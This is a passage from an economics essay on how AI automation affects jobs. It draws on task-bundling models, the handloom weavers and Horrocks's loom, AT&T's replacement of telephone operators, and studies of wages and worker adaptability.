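| as in the boom of 1800–14 | about 38 picks a minute (Horrocks's loom of 1803 was close) | no exact figure; a loom as good as those of 1815 |
| as low as a building labourer's | about 64 (reached around 1820) | about 80 (reached in 1825) |

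Without the dressing machine, Horrocks's loom would not have covered its running costs, even with weavers' pay at its peak. At 39 picks a minute, the mill's return would have been minus 32 per cent because of the wage bill. At the 1818 wage and Horrocks's speed, a factory weaver running one loom cost roughly 70 pence per piece of cloth, out of the 90 pence left after paying for yarn. The dressing machine let one weaver run two looms, which cut this to about 35 pence, and dressing added less than 5 pence. The four dressing machines cost £200, less than a twentieth of the price of the mill.

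The parallel with an AI chain is not exact, since the dressing machine had its own attendants and did not eliminate a check. But in both cases the firm gained little from automating a step until it could also automate the one beside it. Within a year, a cheap machine for a minor neighbouring step made Horrocks's loom a threat to handweavers, though someone who saw the loom in 1802 could reasonably have thought they had nothing to fear from it.

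### Learning and data that carry over

Doing one step often makes a person better at the next. Trammell (2026) argues in *Workflows and Automation* that this is one reason employers combine tasks into jobs, and that it changes the value of partial automation. His summary in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who spends half the time writing code and half fixing it. If the programmer is only half as productive at fixing code that somebody else wrote, a machine that writes all the code saves no time.

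The same could be true of a translator who spends 20 hours on a draft and 20 on revising it. If revising a machine's draft takes 40 hours, because the translator has not yet thought through the text, software that only drafts saves no time. If it takes 27 hours, the software saves 13 hours instead of 20. Software that can also revise saves all 40 hours in either case. Automating the second step is therefore worth far more than automating the first, which gives AI companies a strong reason to work on it. Until they succeed, the connection between drafting and revising protects the translator.

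*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models how workers at a bottleneck may help to train their replacement. In the model, each task produces data whether a person or a machine does it, and AI gets better at a task as the data from it grow. Firms give each task to whichever is cheaper. The returns to more data diminish at a rate set by a number η between 0 and 1, and a lower η means that each extra piece of data helps less.

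When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the economy needs more of the slow ones as it grows, so data on them accumulate until machines can do them more cheaply than people. AI eventually automates nearly all tasks if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is no greater than 1/η. Because η is below one, this condition holds whenever tasks are complements (σ < 1), including at the value of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. In that case, wages rise at first and then stagnate. If σ is greater than 1/η, production may instead concentrate on a few data-rich tasks while people keep the others, and wages then grow without limit. Strong complementarity therefore raises pay at a slow link for a while but leads to the link's automation in the long run.

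Data from one task may also help with another. When a freelancer corrects a machine translation, for example, a company could use the corrections to train editing software. Farboodi and colleagues find that if such connections link every task to every other, directly or through tasks in between, automation eventually spreads through the whole economy, whatever the value of σ. This may take a long time, because AI can improve quickly within a core of closely related, data-rich tasks while little useful data reaches the tasks outside it.

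Farboodi and colleagues do not estimate this theoretical model from data. They assume that machines keep improving without limit as data accumulate and that the data are available to whoever builds the machines. An editor who works on paper or a publisher that keeps its files private contributes no data. Farboodi and colleagues also acknowledge that AI still cannot do some tasks, and that companies now hire lawyers, doctors and journalists to produce training examples.

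Even with these assumptions, the last stages are slow. If the numbers of workers and machines are fixed, the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power of time, so each further halving takes much longer than the one before. If the exponent is one half, it takes four times as long. In these last stages, machines could already do the remaining tasks, but people are cheaper. A large pay rise at one of these tasks could therefore make the machine cheaper, as the weavers' boom did for Horrocks's loom.

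## Jobs that consist of one link and jobs that span several

A handloom weaver's job covered a single link of the cotton chain, turning yarn into cloth, so a machine that wove cloth could do the whole job. A family doctor's job covers many links in a patient's care, from taking the history to diagnosing, prescribing and keeping the record. Software that keeps the record does only one of these, and patients still need the doctor for the rest.

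A job's bundle is the set of tasks it combines. The guidebook publisher has so far had narrow bundles, with translators who only translated and editors who only edited. If each of its 100 workers instead did some of everything, they would all spend 40 per cent of the week translating. If software then doubled their translation speed, the publisher would need 112 workers with ε at 1.5, so nobody would have to leave, whereas 12 of the 40 translators lost their jobs when bundles were narrow. With ε at 0.5 the publisher would need 89 workers, and 11 people would leave instead of 18. Wide bundles do not change how much work the chain needs, but they spread the loss of work at one link across all the workers.

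### Narrow jobs and the reason to automate them

Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that the number of tasks in a job also affects whether a firm will pay to automate them. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. If it is the only task left in a job, the firm saves the whole wage. If 19 others remain, the firm still has to employ someone to do them. Imas therefore worries more about the roughly three million Americans who drive trucks than about management consultants, whose work scores higher on exposure but combines seven or eight different tasks.

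The argument depends on whether firms cut staff as they automate each task. A company with 1,000 people in the same 20-task job could automate one task, save a twentieth of everyone's time and employ 50 fewer people. It would then have as much reason to automate the first task as the last. It has a special incentive to automate the last task only if it has kept everyone on until then. In that case workers may lose their jobs suddenly, as a reader of Imas's essay pointed out, because they become more valuable with each task they lose until the firm automates the last one.

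Counting tasks can also make a job look wider than it is. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) grouped about 19,000 tasks from O\*NET into 38 kinds and estimated how workers in each occupation divide their time among them. One kind took up more than half the time in only 2 per cent of occupations, so few occupations look narrow by this measure. But a literary translator's tasks mostly belong to a single link, and if the publisher buys the finished translation from software, the translator loses them all at once.

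### How one worker divides time among several tasks

The most influential argument that wide jobs benefit from automation comes from Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*. They took Kremer's model, in which the qualities of a product's tasks multiply, and applied it to one person's working time. A job has n tasks, and the worker has h hours to divide among them. When the worker does a task, its quality is a times the hours spent on it, where a is the worker's productivity. A machine does a task at a fixed quality θ for a rent of r. Because qualities multiply, the worker does best by giving each remaining task the same amount of time. If machines do k of the n tasks:

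output = θ^k × (a × h / (n − k))^(n − k)

A hypothetical doctor has 30 minutes for each patient and three tasks: working out what is wrong, explaining the treatment and writing up the record. Spending ten minutes on a task gives it a quality of 1, so a visit with ten minutes on each task and no software is worth 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. With software, the value of a visit depends on how many tasks the software does and how well.

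| Tasks done by software | Doctor's minutes on each remaining task | Software quality 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| one | 15 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.25 | 2.93 |
| two | 30 | 0.48 | 1.08 | 3 | 5.07 |
| all three | none left | 0.06 | 0.22 | 1 | 2.20 |

If software writes the record 60 per cent as well as the doctor did, the visit is still worth 35 per cent more, because the doctor now has 15 minutes each for the diagnosis and the explanation, and both improve by half. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. With three tasks, automating one pays off, before counting the software's rent, as long as the software is at least 44 per cent as good as the doctor was.

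The table also shows why a firm cannot decide task by task what to automate. At a quality of 0.6, automating any one task raises the value of the visit. Automating a second task then lowers it from 1.35 to 1.08, although the software is just as good at both. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual method, which compares a person and a machine at each task separately, is incomplete.

Firms may also have to automate several tasks at once for software to be worth buying. Suppose each unit of output is worth 100 to the clinic, and software costs 200 per task. At a quality of 1.3, automating one task leaves the clinic with 93 after paying for the software, down from 100. Automating two leaves it with 107. As software gradually improves, the clinic buys none until quality reaches about 1.29, then automates two tasks together. A doctor there would see no change for years and then lose two thirds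 of the job's tasks in one purchase.

Optimists most often cite the result that the worker's income can rise. With one task automated at a quality of 1, the visit is worth 225 instead of 100, and the clinic needs someone to do the two remaining tasks to get the extra value. Full automation also becomes harder to justify, because the software has to compete with a doctor who gives all 30 minutes to one task and does it at a quality of 3. Gans and Goldfarb therefore expect exposure scores, which add up tasks one by one, to overstate displacement wherever tasks are complements.

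This depends on quality rising in proportion to time, without limit. Half an hour of explanation is unlikely to be three times as good as ten minutes. If the doctor has nothing useful to do with the extra time, the clinic can shorten the visit to 20 minutes. It then needs two doctors instead of three, unless it attracts 50% more patients.

The model also assumes that workers keep the same job and fixed hours, and use the freed time within that job. Whether an employer would allow this depends on demand. When the machine makes every worker in the occupation more productive, the occupation behaves like a single link that accounts for the whole cost, so employment grows only if ε is above one. The rise in pay is also uncertain once software can nearly do the rest of the job. In his post on forecasting, Gans notes that better software then makes the worker's contribution more valuable but also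 gives the firm a better alternative to the worker.

### What it costs to take a task out of a job

Gans and Goldfarb assume that one person does all the tasks that machines do not. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, ask whether those remaining tasks need to stay together. In their two-task model, AI can either help a worker who does both tasks or do one task alone while a person does only the other. The outcome depends on the cost of splitting the job. If that cost is low, the bundle is weak, and AI takes over one task and leaves the worker with the other. If it is high, the bundle is strong, and the worker keeps both tasks and does them better with AI's help.

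A tax adviser might spend an hour preparing each client's return and an hour giving advice. With AI as an assistant, preparation takes half an hour, so each client takes an hour and a half. If AI prepares the return alone, the adviser spends an hour on advice, plus the time needed to find out what the software did and why. If that takes 10 minutes, the firm saves time by splitting the job, but if it takes 50, the adviser is better off using AI as an assistant.

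Whether or not the job is split, the number of advisers depends on demand. If the price follows the adviser's time, a firm with 100 advisers would need about 76 after the split and 87 with the bundle intact when ε is 0.5. When ε is 1.5, it would need about 131 after the split and 115 with the bundle intact. Garicano and colleagues find that AI reduces the demand for workers in weak-bundle occupations when customers respond little enough to price. Even with a strong bundle, where each sale still needs a person, some advisers in this example could lose their jobs.

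The effect on pay may matter more than the effect on the number of jobs. An adviser who no longer prepares tax returns does not need to know how, so more people can do the job. According to the summary of a talk by Garicano in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), unbundling threatens workers more than automation does. If handing work over becomes cheaper, AI will do more of the tasks until "only shells of jobs remain", and pay will fall because so many people can do what is left.

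In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano gives three reasons why splitting a job can be expensive. The first is that nobody can tell in advance which task a customer will need. A customer may phone about a small fault and turn out to have a serious problem with the account. One of his co-authors spent time at a customer service company in Hangzhou that had used its own AI model for two years. It still needed human agents because, according to a manager there, constantly switching between AI and people would cost too much.

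Tasks also belong together when doing one makes a person better at the other, as with a translator who revises faster after writing the draft. The remaining reason is liability. If a person signs a document that AI drafted and it turns out to be wrong, clients and regulators want to know who is responsible.

Garicano's example of a weak bundle is the travel agent. Online booking separated the search for flights and hotels from the agent's advice, and travel agents' employment in the United States is now more than 60 per cent below its peak around 2000. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies, however, rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025. Garicano attributes this to automation taking over the weak part of the job and leaving the remaining agents with the strong part. But if the agents who booked cheap package holidays were the worst paid and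 lost their jobs, their departure alone could explain some of the rise.

### Firms redraw the job

A firm that removes a task from a job can also rearrange the remaining tasks. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), tasks range from the least to the most expert, and an employer has to pay a worker at the rate for the most expert task in the job. Giving easy tasks to an expert therefore wastes expensive time. If somebody else does them, that person has to reconstruct what the expert already knew. Firms draw the boundaries between jobs where these two losses balance.

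Automation can narrow or widen a job. If a machine works through a standard interface that anyone can use, the firm can remove the task and split up the rest of the job. If running the machine takes knowledge that only the jobholder has, a mid-level job tends to widen. AI can also redraw jobs without automating anything, by making it easier for one person to take over work from another. For example, with a good summary of a case file, a firm could hand the case to a lower-paid colleague halfway through.

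The change can also hurt people whose task was never part of the expert's job. Suppose a partner in a law firm costs 200 an hour and a junior lawyer 50. The junior takes 10 hours to draft a contract, and the partner needs an hour to catch up on it before negotiating, for a total of 700. Drafting it alone would take the partner five hours and cost 1,000. Now AI can write the draft if the person instructing it knows what the client wants. The partner knows this and can get a usable draft in an hour, for 200. The junior would need three hours, and the partner would still need an hour to catch up, for a total of 350. The partner therefore takes over the drafting, and the firm no longer needs the junior.

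Gans finds more generally that the same cost of splitting that protects the top job can eliminate the less expert role that used to do the automated task. In the example, the partner's hourly pay does not change either, because negotiating is still the most expert thing the partner does. A strong bundle is therefore reassuring only for the people inside it. Garicano doubts predictions that half of entry-level office jobs will disappear, but still calls the disruption of junior career ladders real.

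Demirer and colleagues derive a similar trade-off from the cost of hand-offs, which makes it hard to predict whether jobs will become wider or narrower. AI that lowers the skill a job requires makes a wide job cheaper to staff, which favours combining tasks. It also makes it cheaper to leave the worker idle during a hand-off, which weakens the reason to combine them. They present their framework as an explanation of what determines a job's width and do not predict how that width will change.

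Some early evidence of jobs being redrawn comes from the freelance platform Upwork, where buyers define each job themselves. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) found that postings asking for AI skills, AI tools or improvements to AI output contained slightly more tasks than others. These postings also more often combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI, even among projects of similar size. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52 per cent higher than those of other postings in the same category and month. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, and the comparison is only descriptive. A larger budget for a larger project does not show that freelancers earn more per hour, or that the people who lost narrower work get these projects.

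Redrawn jobs also make it harder to measure how AI affects wages. In an earlier version of his paper, Gans points out that most studies of this assume each job's tasks are the same as before AI. When the tasks change, the skill that used to justify a worker's pay may no longer matter, and employers may pay mainly for a skill that didn't affect pay before. A study that ignores this could conclude that exposure to AI raised wages when it lowered them, or the reverse.

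### Losing the easy part or the hard part

In the late twentieth century, computers took over much of the routine work of accounting clerks, who had recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, and of inventory clerks, who had compiled stock lists and computed prices. An exposure score would have put both at similar risk. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) tracks both occupations in the United States from 1980 to 2018, with hourly pay adjusted for inflation.

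| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 per cent while nearly a third of their jobs disappeared. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13 per cent, but their number almost tripled. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks left after automation. Without the routine bookkeeping, accounting clerks spent more time on problems that took specialised knowledge, so fewer people qualified for the job. Calculations had been the hardest part of inventory clerks' work, and what remained was mostly counting, stocking and weighing, which almost anyone could do.

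They tested this explanation on 303 occupations. To avoid judging each task themselves, they scored the vocabulary of its description, since rare words that belong to one field usually indicate specialised work. They then compared the official task lists of 1977 and 2018 to find the tasks each occupation had lost and gained. A task counted as expert or inexpert relative to the rest of its own occupation, so the same task could be the easy part of one job and the hard part of another. When an occupation lost inexpert tasks, its pay tended to rise and its number of workers to fall, and the reverse tended to happen when it lost expert tasks.

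The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks grew and those that lost tasks shrank, as they would if demand for their work had changed. A change in expertise works like a change in the supply of workers, because it affects how many people can do the job. Wages and employment can therefore move in opposite directions. By 2018, for example, bookkeepers' pay had risen but their employment had fallen sharply. Either measure alone is a poor guide to how workers have fared.

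Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the accounting clerks' lost employment may also have come from limited demand. Their model assumes that demand for each occupation's work is elastic, but companies may not need much more bookkeeping when it gets cheaper. A business keeps one set of accounts, so this seems likely to account for part of the lost employment. Limited demand does not explain why the remaining clerks' pay rose so much. Demand alone is also a weaker explanation for the inventory clerks, since employers who wanted three times as many clerks would normally have had to pay them more.

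Taxi drivers are a more recent case. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson says that satellite navigation automated the drivers' knowledge of local streets, which led to lower wages and many more drivers. According to slides for an MIT (2026) course, the number of drivers grew by 209 per cent between 2000 and 2018, while their relative wages fell by 5 per cent. Navigation was probably not the only cause, because ride-hailing companies spread in the same years and in many cities let people drive without a taxi licence.

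AI can also remove either the tedious part of a job or the part that requires thought, and which part it removes can differ between people with similar tools. *Whose job is safe from AI?* (Harford, 2025) contrasts the spreadsheet, which took the tedious part out of accountants' work, with a headset that tells warehouse workers which item to pick next. The headset removed what little thinking the job still required.

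### Who gains when the mix of tasks changes

The averages for an occupation do not show what happened to the people in it. The accounting clerks of 2018 were mostly not the clerks of 1980, and a clerk who was good at careful arithmetic but poor at solving problems probably did not get the 39 per cent. Freund and Mann try to estimate effects on individuals. In their model each worker has a different level of skill at each kind of task and chooses the occupation that suits those skills. When software takes over a task, the others take up the freed time, so a worker's pay in the same occupation changes as follows:

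change in log pay = change common to the occupation + w × (skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task)

Here w is the share of working time that the automated task took. Skills are also in logarithms, and skill at the remaining tasks is an average weighted by the time each takes. Suppose lawyers spend 40 per cent of their time processing documents and 60 per cent with clients. One lawyer scores 0.3 on documents and −0.1 on clients, and another has these scores reversed. When software takes over the documents, the formula gives 0.4 × (−0.1 − 0.3) = −0.16 for the first lawyer, a pay cut of about 15 per cent. The second gains 0.16, or about 17 per cent, despite having the same job title and the same exposure.

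Freund and Mann inferred workers' skills at 38 kinds of task from pay and career choices in a long-running American survey that began in 1979, because nobody records those skills directly. For example, if somebody has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, their pay in the first job indicates how well they code, and their pay in the second then indicates how well they write. To predict what language models would automate, Freund and Mann used the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues.

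In projections from 2025, average pay rises in the most exposed occupations, such as office and administrative work, but much of the rise comes from a change in who does the work. People who chose these jobs because they were good at processing information lose the most, and many leave for lower-paid occupations. Those who are good with customers or at coordinating other people stay and earn more. The largest gains go to newcomers who could not do these jobs well before because they were bad at the part that software now does.

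That version assumed that customers would buy any amount of an occupation's work at the same price, which ruled out losses from weak demand. Freund and Mann dropped this assumption in a 2026 revision, which models the whole economy. In the revised model, moderate exposure still benefits workers on average, but high exposure harms them, and results differ widely within each occupation. Low earners gain more than high earners, because social skills become more valuable and analytical skills less so.

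Parts of the method probably make these projections too optimistic. In the 2025 version, skills never change, and workers can move to any other occupation without retraining or unemployment. The projections also assume that the employer keeps the remaining tasks together in one job, as Autor and Thompson's model does, and neither paper models why tasks belong together. If a law firm gave the client work to two specialists instead, the lawyer who was good with clients might not gain anything.

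Tracking an occupation instead of the people in it can be misleading, as factory weaving shows. Freund and Mann mention that weavers continued to work in large numbers after the power loom, although their work shifted to fixing faults and watching several looms. In Britain the job did change as the model predicts, but the new work went mostly to women in the factories, not to the former handweavers.

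### Who decides whether a bundle holds

The law makes some jobs harder to split, though economists usually attribute the difficulty to the work itself. Garicano contrasts accountants with bookkeeping clerks. A 2013 study put the chance of automation for accountants and auditors at 94 per cent, yet the United States now has 1.6 million of them, and official projections show their number growing by 5 per cent by 2034 while the number of clerks falls by 6 per cent. Part of an accountant's job is to sign audits. Banks and regulators rely on that signature, and the accountant is legally responsible for it. A legislature could change the rules on who may sign, or on how much of the work the signer must do personally. One accountant who signs for work done by software could replace several who each did their own.

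A licence also restricts only those who sell the service. Customers can still do the work themselves with software, as the growing number of Americans who represent themselves in federal court may be doing. Travel agents had no such protection. Travellers could still get advice and tickets from the same person, but most wanted only the tickets. An unbundled service can replace a bundled one even if it is worse, provided that it is cheap enough and customers do not mind the difference.

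In other jobs the employer decides whether to split the work. Harlequin's translators had done both the draft and the revision, and a translator could argue that each improved the other. The publisher still tested an arrangement with software and freelance correctors. Readers may never learn how a book was translated, so lower quality may not reduce sales much. A strong bundle protects workers only if the person paying notices the loss of quality when the tasks are separated.

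Some tasks are bundled into one job because passing on information used to be difficult. Autor and Thompson mention that professionals file their own travel expenses because only the traveller knows what each expense was for. Software with access to the traveller's calendar and emails could often work this out. Much of what one colleague must now explain to another is also in written records, so AI may make jobs easier to split even where it cannot do the remaining tasks.

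Jobs can also hold together because employers still need people for work that they cannot describe in advance. Serôdio's *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* gives the example of early industrial England, where merchants paid cottage weavers and spinners by the piece. A contract could set a price per yard, but it could not specify how to adjust a new machine or train a beginner. Serôdio gives this as one reason why factories, which employed people and told them what to do, replaced the cottage system over several decades. But weaving itself was easy to describe and the cloth was easy to inspect, so merchants could buy that one link separately, first from the weavers and later from the mills.

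Nobody has measured the cost of splitting for more than a few occupations, and according to Markus' Academy there is little good research on which bundles will survive. Economists therefore risk circular reasoning if they call a bundle strong because the job still exists. In the mid-1990s, a travel agent who knew the fares, the hotels and the customer's habits might have seemed to have a strong bundle too. Calling a bundle strong helps predict whether it will survive only if somebody can say beforehand what would lead buyers or employers to accept the parts separately, or the law to allow it.

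## Where displaced workers can go

A worker's outside option is the best work they could get if they left their current job. A translator who loses a contract paying 100 and finds other work at 95 has lost little. If the best other offer is 60, the loss is severe, even when the rest of the publishing chain is hiring.

The jobs available elsewhere also affect the pay of people who stay. Suppose a translator's work is worth 100 to a publisher and the translator's next best job pays 60. Any wage between 60 and 100 leaves both better off than parting, and if they split the difference, the translator earns 80. If other publishers then switch to software and the next best job pays only 40, the same bargain gives the translator 70, although this publisher has automated nothing. A translator with less bargaining power, who gets only a quarter of the difference, would go from 70 to 55.

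A displaced worker's outside option depends partly on whether another employer can use their skills. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, cite research on displaced workers who changed occupation, which found that those who moved to jobs demanding more skill had made up their lost earnings within seven years, while those who moved to less demanding jobs never did. The new jobs must also be within reach, which they were not for most of Britain's hand spinners, and some other trade has to be growing. Retirements can absorb a slow decline. If 3 per cent of a trade's workers retire each year and its work shrinks by 3 per cent a year, nobody has to look for another job, but if the work shrinks by 10 per cent, about 7 per cent of workers do. Workers' bargaining power affects how much of an employer's gains they can claim, wherever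 they end up.

### Why the weavers stayed

In 1820 cotton factory workers earned about a quarter more than handloom weavers, yet most weavers, who were mainly adult men, stayed at their looms. Their experience was worth little elsewhere because almost anyone could learn to weave and, as Allen puts it, the power loom devalued the old skills. Historians disagree about why so few went into the factories.

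Landes, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, thought weavers were "unwilling to trade their independence for the better-paid discipline of the sheds". That independence was real. *Factory Discipline* (Clark 2003) describes European industrial workers before the factories as supervising themselves, setting their own pace, and talking and drinking beer while they worked. Factory owners told them when and how to work, and Clark thinks dislike of this regime explains much of the popular opposition to the Industrial Revolution. Thompson went further and stressed the surveillance, the long monotonous hours and the filthy, crowded towns. On Landes's account, a weaver who kept weaving at home in 1820 was giving up at least 25 pence a week to avoid these conditions. But by the 1830s weavers were working such long hours at home that their independence was worth much less.

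Landes's explanation also works only if there were factory jobs for the weavers to refuse. Between 1806 and 1820 the number of cotton factory workers rose from 90,000 to 126,000. If all 36,000 new jobs had gone to handloom weavers, more than 200,000 weavers would still have been at their looms. Spinning could not take them because mills already did it by machine, and Acemoglu and Johnson find no other booming industry in those years. Returning to farming was presumably difficult too, since enclosure had reduced the common land. Up to 1820, then, the shortage of openings is enough to explain why most weavers stayed at their looms, whatever they thought of factories.

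Between 1820 and 1833, by rough estimates, factory weaving gained more than twice as many workers as handloom weaving lost, but most of the new jobs went to women and children on low pay. Records of who got the jobs don't show whether men were turned away or never applied. Either way, a weaver's daughter had an alternative that the weaver himself did not, and a family could live partly on her wages while he carried on at the loom. That may help explain why handloom weaving took so long to die out.

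Weavers also had almost no political power. Fewer than one British man in ten could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain together. This helps explain why weavers earned so little and why leaving was not much better, but it is a poor explanation of why they stayed, since a vote or a union would not have created factory jobs. Between 1806 and 1820 the real wages of cotton factory workers fell by about 10 per cent, even though their industry was growing and rapidly becoming more productive. Even a lawful union would have struggled to hold up the price of weaving, because its 200,000 or so members would have worked in scattered cottages and newcomers could freely join the trade. Factories, where everyone worked under one roof, would have been easier to organise.

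### Why AT&T took ninety years to replace its operators

Early telephone callers told an operator whom they wanted, and the operator connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to do this in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and redirecting his calls. AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, did not install its first dial telephones until 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island off California, in 1978.

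Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used AT&T's archives to find out why the company took so long to replace its telephone operators. One reason was that the early machines were slow and made mistakes. But nearly everything else in the business also depended on the operators, who timed calls, wrote billing tickets, helped callers who were lost, and put through emergencies. Telephones had no dials, and numbers in big cities combined an exchange name with four digits, which nobody could dial until AT&T put letters next to the digits. Each switch to dial service, which the company called a cutover, required new telephones and directories, rewired exchanges, lessons in dialling for the public, and often a request to regulators for higher charges.

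Their model shows how such connections can block automation. Each activity in the business costs 1 to run by hand. A machine saves α/2 on the switching that the activity needs, and another machine saves α/2 on the activity itself. The firm also saves β whenever the two are done by the same method, either both by hand or both by machine:

cost with everything done by hand = 1 − β

cost with only the switching automated = 1 − α/2

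cost with everything automated = 1 − α − β

If α is 0.2 and β is 0.15, automating the switching alone raises the cost of telephone service from 0.85 to 0.90, while automating everything lowers it to 0.65. But to automate everything, the firm has to pay for every machine at once, which is worthwhile only in a large market or after the machines have improved.

AT&T automated switching to handle calls in large cities. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers, so an exchange area with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. Operators had to learn more positions, calls had to pass through more operators, and service got worse. By the 1920s, operators made up more than half the staff of AT&T, the country's largest employer. AT&T recommended machines for its biggest cities in 1917, and smaller places followed as they grew and the equipment improved.

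Feigenbaum and Gross considered whether automation was difficult because the operator's job combined switching with timing calls and writing tickets. They rejected this explanation because AT&T gave those other tasks to other people when the machines came. For thirty years, operators were protected because the rest of the chain could not work with a machine in their place, not because their job was hard to split. That protection ended abruptly. AT&T needed two or three years to prepare an exchange, but the cutover took a few minutes.

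### Serving operators and the young women who came after them

In 1920 about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators. Because up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, many more women did the job at some point, including nearly 14 per cent of those born around 1900. A second study by Feigenbaum and Gross, *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), measures how dial telephones affected both working operators and the women who would have followed them into the job.

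The cutover dates come from AT&T records and some 26,000 newspaper pages. The study focuses on 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, which usually switched over in a single day. By 1940, 261 of them had switched, and the others served for comparison.

Serving operators were harder to follow, because most women changed their names when they married and can't easily be found in later censuses. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees genealogists had posted online to trace about 27,000 women who were operators in 1920 or 1930 to the census ten years later. They matched most of them with other working women of similar age from the same neighbourhood of about a thousand people, with the same race, birthplace, marital status and family situation. They then compared the gap in outcomes between operators and these neighbours in cities that switched to dial with the same gap in cities that did not.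 The family trees covered only about one operator in six, and Feigenbaum and Gross gave more weight to the kinds of women they were less likely to find.

Ten years later, operators from cities with a cutover were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, cutting their usual tendency to stay in the occupation by about a third. Among those who had been over 25, the gap was 12 to 14 points, and they were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all. For younger operators, the effect on employment was smaller and uncertain. Women who were still working were about 10 points more likely than otherwise to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and the typical pay of their occupations was about 5 per cent lower. Occupational pay understates some women's losses and overstates others', but the census did not record individual earnings until 1940.

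Few of the operators used their experience elsewhere. Cutovers raised the chance of having another job in the telephone industry by only about 1 percentage point, and the chance of running a switchboard for a hotel or another company hardly changed. Towns usually had no rival exchange that could hire them. A government survey published in 1933 followed 78 displaced operators in two cities. After a year, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 worked in other industries, mostly in shops and offices or on private switchboards. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

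Women reaching working age after a cutover fared better. The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell immediately by 50 to 80 per cent, but the share of all young women with jobs did not fall. The estimated change is 0.03 percentage points, and the margin of error makes a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs unlikely but not impossible. The table shows where they worked instead. The figures are changes in the share of working women of each age, in percentage points, except in the last row.

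| Change after a cutover | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| typical pay of their occupations | −1.9% | about no change |

The older group often found office work that paid about as well as switchboard work, and the younger group more often waited tables. Pay in these occupations did not clearly drop, though the data are too limited to rule out a change of 10 per cent in either direction.

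These jobs came from outside the telephone chain. Most of the extra secretaries worked in local industries that had never employed one. Doctors and lawyers may have wanted typists for years but found it hard to compete with the telephone company for young women. In the guidebook chain, the other links grew because the product became cheaper, but telephone service did not get cheaper. AT&T kept the savings and usually asked regulators for higher charges when it installed the dial, and Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the dial saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone.

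Employment of young women fell after a cutover in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, and it held up less well in factory towns, where most jobs went to men. The study covered only white women. AT&T did not hire Black women as operators until after 1940, and many other jobs were closed to them.

The study offers slight evidence that workers' bargaining power can encourage automation, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument about rents would predict. Cities whose operators had formed a union by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have switched to dial by 1940, after controlling for size and other characteristics. Feigenbaum and Gross give this result little weight because company unions had replaced the independent ones by the early 1920s.

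With AI, the early losses seem to have fallen on younger workers instead. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no economy-wide displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19 per cent below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of young people in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The contrast with the operators is smaller than it looks, because the dial also closed switchboard work to young women, and far more completely. Those women found other work, but a gap between occupations cannot show whether today's young workers have done the same. Serving operators suffered because AT&T removed their jobs in a single night, whereas an employer who stops hiring leaves existing staff in place, at least for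 now.

### Measuring who could move

Manning and Aguirre have tried to score how well American workers could cope with losing their jobs, for 356 occupations that cover 96 per cent of the workforce. They combine four measures:

- the median worker's savings and investments after unsecured debts, leaving out homes, vehicles and businesses;
- how closely the skills of the occupation match those of other occupations;
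- how densely packed with jobs the places are where its workers live;
- the share of its workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

The measure of skills is an average over all the other occupations, each weighted by its size and expected growth:

transferability = sum of (jobs × similarity × (1 + growth)) / sum of (jobs × (1 + growth))

Similarity here depends on how important each skill and activity is in the two occupations, and growth is the official forecast for 2024 to 2034. Manning and Aguirre put the four measures on a common scale, average them with equal weights and rank the occupations. A score of 14 means an occupation's average worker is better placed than 14 per cent of American workers.

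They then compared the scores with exposure to AI, using the index of Eloundou and colleagues. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average scores for adaptability, while 6.1 million, or 4.2 per cent of all workers, were in occupations that scored in the bottom quarter. The table lists some of the most exposed occupations.

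| Occupation | Workers | Exposure | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court, municipal and licence clerks | 170,000 | 58% | 11 |
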